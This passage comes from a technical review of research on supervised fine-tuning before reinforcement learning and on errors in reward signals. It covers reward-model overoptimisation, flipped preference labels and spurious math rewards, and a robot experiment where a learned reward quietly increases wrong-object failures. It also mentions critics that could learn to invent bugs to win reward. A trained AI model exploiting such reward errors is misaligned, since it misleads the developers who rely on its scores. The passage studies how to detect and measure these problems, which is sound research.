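| Triple weight on pragmatics | 0.871 (82) | 0.836 (83) | 0.812 (102) | 0.869 (88) |
| Triple weight on semantics | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.816 (92) | 0.928 (96) |

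The first two rewards are mathematically equivalent and differ only in how the code computes them, yet the advantage of SFT for Llama is 0.262 under one and 0.030 under the other. With triple weight on syntax or semantics, Llama does better without SFT. The significance tests compare the outputs of two trained models on the same descriptions, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the models were retrained. A large part of the 0.262 may come from one bad training run.

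SFT increased the number of valid diagrams in nine of the twelve comparisons, but raised syntactic quality in only five. The quality scores exclude invalid diagrams, so they don't reflect this benefit.

### How much training is enough

Comparing SFT with no SFT doesn't show how much SFT a model needs. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with questions about invented people, whom no model could have encountered in pretraining. A typical question is what occupation the business partner of a company's chief editor has. The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to recall the rest from training. The researchers first used SFT to teach Qwen-2.5-1.5B to recall facts and to read them from the prompt, as separate skills. They then trained it with GRPO on questions that need both skills, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and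 0 otherwise.

The team started GRPO from four points in the supervised training:

| SFT steps | SFT loss | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.44 | Poor at all levels of difficulty |
| 2,000 | about 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | about 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | about 0.0004 | No further gain and no harm |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the supervised model's own score on the combined questions rose only moderately, while its result after GRPO improved sharply. The experiment tested only four checkpoints, so it shows only roughly where this change occurs, and the change would probably occur at a different point for another task or model.

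In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues found a similar dependence in a task simple enough to analyse. They trained small transformers from scratch to work out whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples work through the bits one at a time, and the rest give only the answer. The first stage here is ordinary pretraining, but they group SFT with it because both train the model to predict the next token.

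The model soon learns to get the long answers right, but its short answers remain guesses. It writes a long answer 25 per cent of the time, so it is right in 62.5 per cent of its samples (the 25 per cent plus half of the other 75). But if it always picks the most likely next token, it gives a short guess and is right only about half the time.

Reinforcement learning then rewards every long answer but only half of the short ones. If the model learned to reproduce its rewarded answers exactly, each round would double the odds of a long answer. One round would raise the share of long answers from 25 to 40 per cent, past the threshold of about one third at which the most likely answer becomes a long, correct one. This explains why GRPO from a late checkpoint raised accuracy very quickly. GRPO from an early checkpoint sometimes failed even though the answers grew longer, presumably because the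 model had not yet learned to get long answers right. Accuracy with the most likely tokens stayed near 50 per cent throughout pretraining, so it could not be used to tell which checkpoints were ready for GRPO.

### Does a better supervised score predict a better final model?

Developers often start reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the highest test score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. The reward was based on whether the final answers to mathematics problems were correct. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, and the final score was average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

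They compared the supervised score with two other predictors. Held-out loss is the SFT loss on examples that the model did not train on. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The team estimates it by drawing n answers to each problem, of which c are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@64 of about 0.47. Pass@k is a natural predictor of how well GRPO will work, because GRPO learns from a hard problem only when at least one answer in the group is correct.

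The table shows the rank correlation between the final performance each measure predicts and the actual final performance. A value of 1 means the measure ranks all the starting models correctly.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Supervised score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
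| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Starting models with better supervised scores therefore usually become better final models, but the supervised score is the weakest of the three predictors. Held-out loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different sets of examples, because a model has an advantage if its training set resembles the held-out examples.

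Some SFT choices raised the supervised score but made the final model worse. SFT on the shortest examples raised the supervised score quickly but led to a lower final score than SFT on randomly chosen ones. Eight passes over the same data gave a better supervised score than two passes but a worse final model. A little repetition helped in most of the experiments, where two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

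Qwen3-4B behaved differently. More SFT examples substantially raised its supervised score but did not change its final score, and repeated passes over the same examples lowered the final score. Kang and colleagues left this model out of the correlations. They also report the best result from at least four GRPO runs for each kind of SFT, so the correlations describe what a developer can achieve over several runs, and a single run may be harder to predict.

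Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing starting models with about equal scores. One had learned the two skills separately, and the others had trained on a small share of the combined questions. They then trained all the models with GRPO on the same 12,800 questions. The others barely improved, but the model that had learned the skills separately rose from 35 to 73 per cent on familiar question patterns and from 24 to 51 per cent on questions with relations it had never practised.

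That contrast is weaker in a second model family, where the better start depended on which questions the final model had to answer. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the model that started from combined questions gained 32 percentage points on familiar patterns and reached 84 per cent, against 75 per cent for the model that started from separate skills. The latter kept its advantage only on unpractised relations, at 37 against 17 per cent.

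### Over-training and lost diversity

Over-training means continuing SFT on the same examples until the model fits them closely but gets worse on new ones. The SFT loss doesn't reward keeping alternative answers, so an over-trained model can end up writing nearly the same answer every time. Its score may still be good, but GRPO has few differences between its answers to learn from.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) measured this loss in two programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They gave each model between one and about six passes of SFT over 5,000 problems, then 400 steps of GRPO with a reward for passing all unit tests, and repeated every run with three seeds. They measured diversity by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

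For Qwen, the supervised score and the final result moved in opposite directions. Between 1 and 5.8 passes, pass@1 before GRPO rose from 0.151 to 0.187, and entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120. The highest pass@10 during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481. The rank correlation between supervised score and final result was −0.75, while Kang and colleagues found values of about +0.75. The correlations may differ in sign because Aphale and Liu varied only the number of passes, whereas Kang and colleagues also varied the number of examples, and extra examples can improve both scores.

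The effect was much smaller in the same paper's fuller evaluation, which used 128 samples per problem instead of 20. After GRPO, pass@10 was 0.597 for the model that started with one pass of SFT and 0.553 for the one that started with 5.8 passes. The best start had 1.9 passes. GRPO lowered pass@10 from every Qwen start, by 0.017 to 0.148. The longest SFT still gave the worst result, but the paper's headline drop of 0.325 probably overstates the harm.

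DeepSeek showed no such harm. Its starting models solved 35 to 41 per cent of problems per attempt, and all of them improved slightly under GRPO. Aphale and Liu explain the difference with the mixed-group calculation, in which more than half of all groups of eight contain no correct answer when the success rate is below 8.3 per cent. DeepSeek stayed far above that level. In one Qwen run that started from the model with the longest SFT, the success rate had dropped to 8.5 per cent by step 50 and to 2 per cent by step 200. The missing signal can explain why the run did not recover, but it explains the initial fall less well, since groups without a signal should leave the model roughly unchanged. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, a form of SFT that discourages extreme confidence, helped the over-trained model recover.

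*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) also reports smaller gains from over-trained starting models, along with over-confident predictions. A simple loss of gradient does not fit its measurements, because the over-trained models had larger gradients during reinforcement learning than moderately trained ones. Their parameters still changed less, possibly because the gradients from successive batches pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out.

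Low entropy is not always harmful either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, entropy fell by almost half between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT, but the result after GRPO was no worse. Their model had learned skills that it could still combine in new ways, whereas Aphale and Liu's model had been trained repeatedly on complete solutions to the same 5,000 problems. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign that a developer can check against held-out loss or with a short trial run.

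### Does the starting model set a ceiling?

Language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, so the closed-form solution does not completely rule out any text. The dispute is over whether reinforcement learning can, in practice, produce solutions that the starting model would almost never find.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argue that current reinforcement learning methods do not give models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. Measured by pass@k, the trained models did better than their base models at small k but worse at large k. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reach solutions that the base model could already find, but the model loses some of the rarer ones.

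Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reply in *ProRL* that most training runs are too short to show what reinforcement learning can do. They trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model. The trained model then solved some problems that the base model failed in every attempt. The resets matter for the theory because the penalty no longer ties the model to its original starting point. The size of the gains still depended on how competent the base model already was at the task.

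Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new strategies when the starting model has the necessary skills, and otherwise only makes existing strategies more frequent. In their experiment, one starting model had learned two skills separately, and its GRPO-trained version stayed clearly ahead of the supervised version even at 512 attempts per question. When the starting model had instead trained directly on questions that combined the skills, the supervised version caught up at about 32 attempts.

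Training before reinforcement learning may also affect the result. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises experiments that applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. SFT followed by reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already gave, while reinforcement learning without SFT could also improve pass@k at large k. This fits the evidence that heavy SFT removes alternative answers.

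Pass@k cannot prove that a skill is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5 per cent chance of solving it in 512. The gap that Cheng and colleagues found therefore shows that the combined skill was very rare in the starting model, but not whether it was missing. The difference matters little to a developer, because a training run that samples 8 or 64 outputs per prompt would almost never produce such a rare solution to reward. The model would have to learn the skill on easier problems and transfer it to harder ones. The evidence fits a soft ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve, which depends on the skills in the starting model, the range of tasks and the length of training.

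### What carries over to critics

Only one of these experiments, by Zheng and colleagues, used a learned reward. The others based the reward on final-answer checks, unit tests or fixed metrics. Critics trained with a revision or verdict reward are closest to this second group.

The results that depend on sampling should also apply to critics, wherever the reward comes from. For example, an over-trained critic may write the same critique eight times in a group of eight. Some SFT is likely to help a critic that has to follow a fixed format, as it helped the process models produce valid diagrams. The specific numbers, such as 2,000 steps or two passes, apply only to the tasks they came from.

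Pass@k works less well for critic models. For a revision reward, a developer could sample 64 critiques of an answer and count how often at least one leads to a correct revision. But if the revising model repairs the answer without help in 5 per cent of attempts, at least one of 64 useless critiques will be followed by a correct revision 96 per cent of the time. Pass@k is even less informative for a verdict reward, since a critic that guesses at random would give at least one correct verdict in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. With a preference reward model, the best of 64 critiques is just the one with the highest score, and that score may be high because of an error in the reward. Held-out loss avoids these problems because it needs only example critiques kept out of training, though it assumes that those examples are good.

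A learned reward also makes it harder to tell which starting model was better. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reward model sets the upper limit for the policy. They also found that response length, KL divergence and perplexity (how unpredictable the model finds the text) were better indicators of whether training was stable than the reward. Two critics trained from different starting models could reach the same reward, one by finding more real bugs and the other by inventing bugs. To compare the starting models, a developer would need people or tests to check the critiques independently of the reward model.

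## Experiments that put errors into the reward

Judging a trained model independently of its reward model is expensive when people have to do the checking. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI introduced a cheaper method, which uses a second, larger reward model as the standard of truth. Other teams have since kept the starting model fixed and changed the reward in a known way, for example by flipping preference labels or supplying wrong reference answers. These experiments trained assistants, mathematics models and robot controllers rather than critics.

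### The gold-reward design

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. On these labels they trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The policy never trained on the gold score, so they could use that score to track true quality throughout the run.

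The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its supervised starting model. The gain in gold score then follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\mu - \nu \log d)$$

where μ and ν are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(μ/ν − 1), with a gain of νe^(μ/ν − 1). Larger proxies had about the same μ but a smaller ν, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. To take invented numbers, if μ is 1 and ν falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20, and the best gain increases by about a third.

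More data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but training for four passes over the original set did not.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

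The labels contained no flips, so all the error came from the proxies' failure to reproduce the gold model. Suppose that a proxy's score were the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. An output with proxy score s would then have an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

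If X and Z had equal variances, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. It did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise did not meet these assumptions or that another kind of error contributed. A systematic reward error would also make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used no reinforcement learning. Instead they either picked the best of several samples or reweighted the starting model's outputs. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

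$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. If this relationship holds, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the highest achievable gain by about 11 per cent.

The same formula still fit when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy. However, they drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which mostly reverses pairs with nearly equal gold scores. Flipping every pair with the same probability is a harsher test because it also reverses pairs with clearly different scores.

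### Flipping 30 per cent of preference labels

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) ran this harsher test to motivate Collaborative Reward Modeling, their method for filtering out bad labels. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared an assistant's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the published labels and another after flipping 30 per cent of them at random. They then trained a policy against each with PPO, starting from the same supervised model. A separate open reward model supplied the gold score. Unlike the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it was not used to label the training data.

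Training consistently improved the gold score with the published labels, but with the flipped labels the score declined late in training and the policy moved further from its starting model. On prompts that test helpfulness, the win rate was 74.3 per cent with the published labels and 48.7 per cent with the flipped ones. These rates add up to more than 100, so they don't come from comparing the two policies with each other. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 determines win rates by comparing a policy's responses with the example responses used in SFT.

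Random flips may do so much damage because a reward model trained on limited data can fit some of the flipped labels and learn to give high scores to the wrong features, which makes its errors systematic. With unlimited data, it would still rank the responses correctly. If 95 per cent of raters prefer a response, flipping 30 per cent of the labels leaves an apparent majority of 68 per cent, although the score gap would shrink from about 3 to about 0.75. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with both the late decline and the larger KL divergence. A smaller score gap alone would tend to keep the policy closer to its start, unless the training code rescales the rewards.

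Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 20 to 30 per cent of the published HH-RLHF preferences were already noisy. Flipping 30 per cent of all labels would raise that share to only 38 to 42 per cent, because some flips correct existing mistakes. The experiment therefore compares moderate noise with heavy noise. It also compares only one reward model of each kind, so it does not show how much the win rates would vary between runs, though a gap of 26 points is large.

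The reward models' test accuracy did little to predict this gap. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy after flipping 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in two datasets. RewardBench is a separate benchmark for reward models, and Skywork-Reward is a more carefully selected set of preferences.

| Labels flipped | Trained and tested on HH-RLHF | Trained on HH-RLHF, tested on RewardBench | Trained on Skywork-Reward, tested on RewardBench |
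|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.05% | 66.53% | 83.85% |
| 20% | 66.47% | 65.78% | 69.41% |
| 40% | 59.99% | 64.42% | 60.60% |

If accuracy at the 30 per cent flip rate lies between the accuracies at the neighbouring rates, the flips lowered the HH-RLHF reward model's accuracy on its own test set by between 2 and 8 points. Errors in the test labels may hide part of the loss. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score 75 per cent.

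### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) poses a stronger challenge to judging reward models by their test accuracy. It found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Theorems by Razin and colleagues (2025) allow for such a result, and they cite three papers that observed something similar.

Chen and colleagues trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary the reward models' accuracy, the team stopped their training at different points, from 2 steps to several thousand. They then ran PPO with each reward model and scored the resulting policies with three other reward models, one for each quality.

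| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time can still rank policies correctly over many answers if its errors are random, but its ranking can be wrong if a policy has learned to produce the kind of answer the judge overrates. Errors that the judges share with the most accurate reward models do not easily explain the paradox, though, because such errors should favour the policies trained on those models.

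Chance could also help explain why the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The team searched for the best policy across many reward models and training lengths. If accuracy made no difference and they tried 20 reward models, the most accurate one would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the best policy. This result is therefore weak evidence unless the same reward models do best again when the team repeats the runs.

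Varying accuracy through the length of training also changes the size and spread of the reward model's scores, which affect how fast a policy learns. A reward model trained for only 2 steps has learned very little, so its 64 per cent accuracy on factuality probably reflects how common one of the labels is. For relevance and completeness, the reward model behind the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as the theory of Razin and colleagues would suggest, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards. The team stopped any PPO run whose KL divergence passed a threshold, so some policies may have trained for longer than others.

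In the gold-reward experiments, by contrast, policies generally got higher gold scores when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more data. The same gold model defined the correct labels and scored the policies. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size. Accuracy is therefore useful, but a few extra points do not guarantee a better policy, especially when the reward models' scores differ in other ways.

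### Wrong reference answers in mathematics

Researchers disagree about whether wrong labels matter much when a program can check the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model entirely on answers labelled as incorrect. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy came within 5 per cent of that of the same model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped up to 40 per cent of rewards at random and still saw a large improvement on the same test.

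Zhu and Kang argue that many of the supposedly incorrect labels in the experiment by Shao and colleagues were correct. These labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the dataset's reference answers. Some problems have several valid answers but the dataset lists only one, and some correct answers were in a form that the checking program did not recognise. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the labels and found that 8 were correct.

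They then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker compared each label with the list. GPT-5 judged the labels the checker had not matched. The researchers inspected 100 of its decisions, added the mistakes they found to its instructions and repeated the process with a new sample. The final sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This procedure removed 16.4 per cent of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

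The two estimates of contamination do not agree well. If 16.4 per cent of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1 per cent of the time. The first sample may have been unusual, or the procedure may have missed some correct labels. If it did miss some, training on labels that are all wrong would probably do more harm than Zhu and Kang measured.

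Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on the remaining wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct ones. It scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Training on wrong answers also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the base model did before reinforcement learning.

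Another comparison varied the noise, or share of wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points at 10 per cent noise, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100 per cent. At full noise, accuracy fell by 11.4 points on AIME, 8.6 on MATH-500 and 8.9 on AMC. Responses also became shorter, with the average on AIME falling from 1,343 to 932 tokens.

Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The steady decline supports this, but the evidence of harm at the lowest levels is weak. The two years of AIME in the test contain 60 problems, so one problem is worth 1.7 points, more than the average loss at 10 per cent noise. Even on 500 problems, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The results show that heavy noise does serious harm and that light noise probably does some.

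Contamination may explain only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues. If 16 per cent of their labels were correct, the true noise rate was 84 per cent, and linear interpolation between the losses at 10 and 100 per cent noise gives a loss of about 8 points. If 40 per cent were correct, as in the sample of 20, the estimate falls to about 6 points, closer to the 5 per cent they reported. The correct labels may also have had an unusually large effect because the model already tended to produce those answers.

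The disagreement with Lv and colleagues has a simpler explanation, which is that they flipped each reward independently. At a flip rate of 40 per cent in each direction, the factor 1 − a − b is still 0.2, so the average update points the right way and learning is only slower. Zhu and Kang instead used fixed wrong answers, which push the model towards the same mistake every time a problem comes up.

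Their wrong answers were also easy for the model to find, because the same model had written them. During training, it received about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answers as the comparison model received on the correct ones, and its entropy was 9 per cent lower on average. Wrong labels from an unrelated source might be harder to match and so reinforce the model's own mistakes less, but they can still lower accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random answers as references, the model's accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

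### A robot reward that hides a growing failure

In these mathematics experiments, a drop in accuracy revealed the harm. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a systematic reward error in *CRITICHACK* that makes one kind of failure more common even while the success rate improves. The "critic" in their title is a learned reward model that scores images of a robot at work but doesn't write feedback.

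The simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In a "wrong-object failure", it pulls the upper drawer further open instead. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO, taking the reward either from a model called Robometer or from the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run lasted 5,040 attempts, and they tested every final policy on the same 512 simulated cases.

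They ran each condition five times, then three more times on a second machine with new random seeds. The table shows the range of changes from the starting policy, in percentage points.

| Change after training | Robometer reward | True completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-object failures, first five runs | +9.2 to +13.5 | −0.4 to +4.1 |
| Wrong-object failures, three repeat runs | +7.4 to +11.7 | 0.0 to +3.9 |
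| Successes, first five runs | +9.4 to +11.7 | +11.7 to +17.6 |
| Successes, three repeat runs | +8.4 to +11.3 | +14.5 to +16.8 |

Every run with the Robometer reward increased wrong-object failures more than any run with the true reward did. With eight runs per reward, the average difference was 8.3 points (95 per cent interval about 5 to 11.6). The starting policy, task and algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect.

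Two common checks would have missed the problem. Success rates rose, and Robometer appeared to separate successes from failures well. On the starting policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, in which the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91.4 per cent of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, the figure was only 53.9 per cent, close to guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average:

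$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The closed-form solution under a KL penalty explains why these failures grew. With λ = 1/β, as before, and for weak optimisation, the probability p(k) of a type of outcome k changes as

$$\frac{d \log p(k)}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid k] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

where both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures were both well above the overall average, so both became more common at the expense of the low-scoring failures. A bad outcome can therefore spread even when the reward model ranks it below a good one.

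Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that a developer can run before training. The developer collects attempts by the starting policy, sorts them by type, and checks whether a known type of failure scores higher than the attempts it is likely to replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The test predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. These stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The test's predictions were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and the team made seven of them before training.

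The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials with the starting policy, 24.2 per cent after Robometer training and 10.0 per cent after training with the true reward.

A developer could apply the same test to critics by sampling critiques from the starting model, having experts sort them into real bugs, plausible false bugs and vague comments, and comparing the average reward of each group. If false bugs score well above the average critique, reinforcement learning is likely to produce more of them, even if real bugs score higher. The test works only for types of failure that the developer thinks to look for and that the starting model already produces.

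### From injected errors to natural ones

Injecting errors lets researchers control how much of the reward is wrong and compare runs that begin from the same model. However, random flips don't reproduce the patterns that natural errors have because of their causes. In one HH-RLHF example that Zhang and colleagues quote, the preferred response explains how to break into a neighbour's house and steal jewellery, while the rejected one declines to help. Many labels of this kind would teach a reward model to favour compliance with harmful requests. The same number of random flips would be spread over all kinds of request and mostly weaken the preferences the model learns.

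Correcting natural errors and training again measures their effect more directly. Zhu and Kang did this with the 600 database-query examples from BIRD that they had checked. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and evaluated them on a separately corrected test set. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version. The mathematics model lost a similar amount when all its training answers were wrong, although the tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison.

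Zhang and colleagues tried a less laborious version for preference data, without correcting any labels. They kept the half of the dataset that a reward model found easiest to fit and trained a new reward model on it. The policy trained with this new reward model won 40.7 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and lost 21.6 per cent. With the full dataset, the figures were 32.0 and 25.0 per cent. Removing wrong labels may explain the improvement, but the easiest half also contains more clear-cut pairs, which may be better training data for other reasons.

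Experiments with a fixed error rate also don't capture what happened in the gold-reward experiments, where the proxy became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. They may therefore understate the risk for a critic trained against a preference reward model.

The gold-reward design can miss errors that the gold model and the proxy share, because it measures agreement with the gold model. If both models overrate long, confident critiques, a critic could learn to write them and its gold score would still rise. Answers with deliberately inserted bugs, like the edited list function, provide a check that does not depend on any reward model, at least for those bugs. To measure how much natural errors harm a critic, a developer could have experts correct a few hundred real preference labels or reference answers, then train critics from the same starting model on the original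 and corrected versions.

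## Experiments in which the starting model and the reward errors vary together

The theory predicts that the harm from a bad reward depends on the starting model. Testing this requires experiments that vary both the starting model and the reward. The largest such experiment trained mathematics models, and several teams have since tried to explain its surprising results.

### Random and wrong rewards for ten models

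In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with five rewards, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics. It answered 49.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly before reinforcement learning and improved with all five rewards.

| Reward | An output gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
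| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward is the most puzzling. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.5, so the factor 1 − a − b and the expected policy gradient are both zero. Rewarding many correct answers doesn't change this, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which gives equally many correct answers a negative advantage.

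Other models responded differently. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with the true reward. Llama models, from Meta, gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Replacing the true reward with a random one reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain by only 7.7 points, but eliminated nearly all of the OLMo2 models' gains.

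The harm clearly depended on the starting model, but not simply on how good that model was. These families differ in their initial scores, their pretraining data, and how they tend to solve mathematics problems.

### Behaviours the model already has

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code while solving a problem, even though it cannot run the code and has to predict the output. The table compares four models before reinforcement learning. The last column shows the results when the researchers forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python.

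| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0 per cent in one place and 35.0 in another. Only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.)

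Training with the random reward raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, a little under half of the actual gain. Using the prompt to force the model to write code added 15 points. The increased use of code therefore explains a substantial part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

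Another experiment withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. The incorrect-label reward produced smaller gains on harder tests but still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so some other change must have contributed. One possibility is less repetition, since a reward for avoiding repeated text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

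Qwen2.5-7B performs worse with code than without it, and the incorrect-label reward also made it use code less, which a random reward cannot do. Wrong labels can contain useful information because some are close to the right answer and because a response needs a readable final answer to match any label. Zhu and Kang also found that some of the labels were correct.

### How much of the gain needs training

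Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt, so its score before training depends heavily on which prompt researchers use. Shao and colleagues tried several, including meaningless Latin placeholder text.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, prompt labelled "Math Problem" | 55.8% |
| Untrained, prompt from the Sober evaluation study | 61.6% |
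| Untrained, prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% |
| Untrained, placeholder text | 68.8% |
| Random reward, default prompt | 70.8% |
| True reward, default prompt | 78.5% |

The model trained with the random reward scored only 2 points higher than the untrained model with its best prompt, which is within sampling error on 500 problems. The model trained with the true reward scored almost 10 points higher. Placeholder text does not always help, and picking the best of several prompts overstates the untrained model's performance, but the comparison suggests that random rewards mostly brought out performance the model was already capable of.

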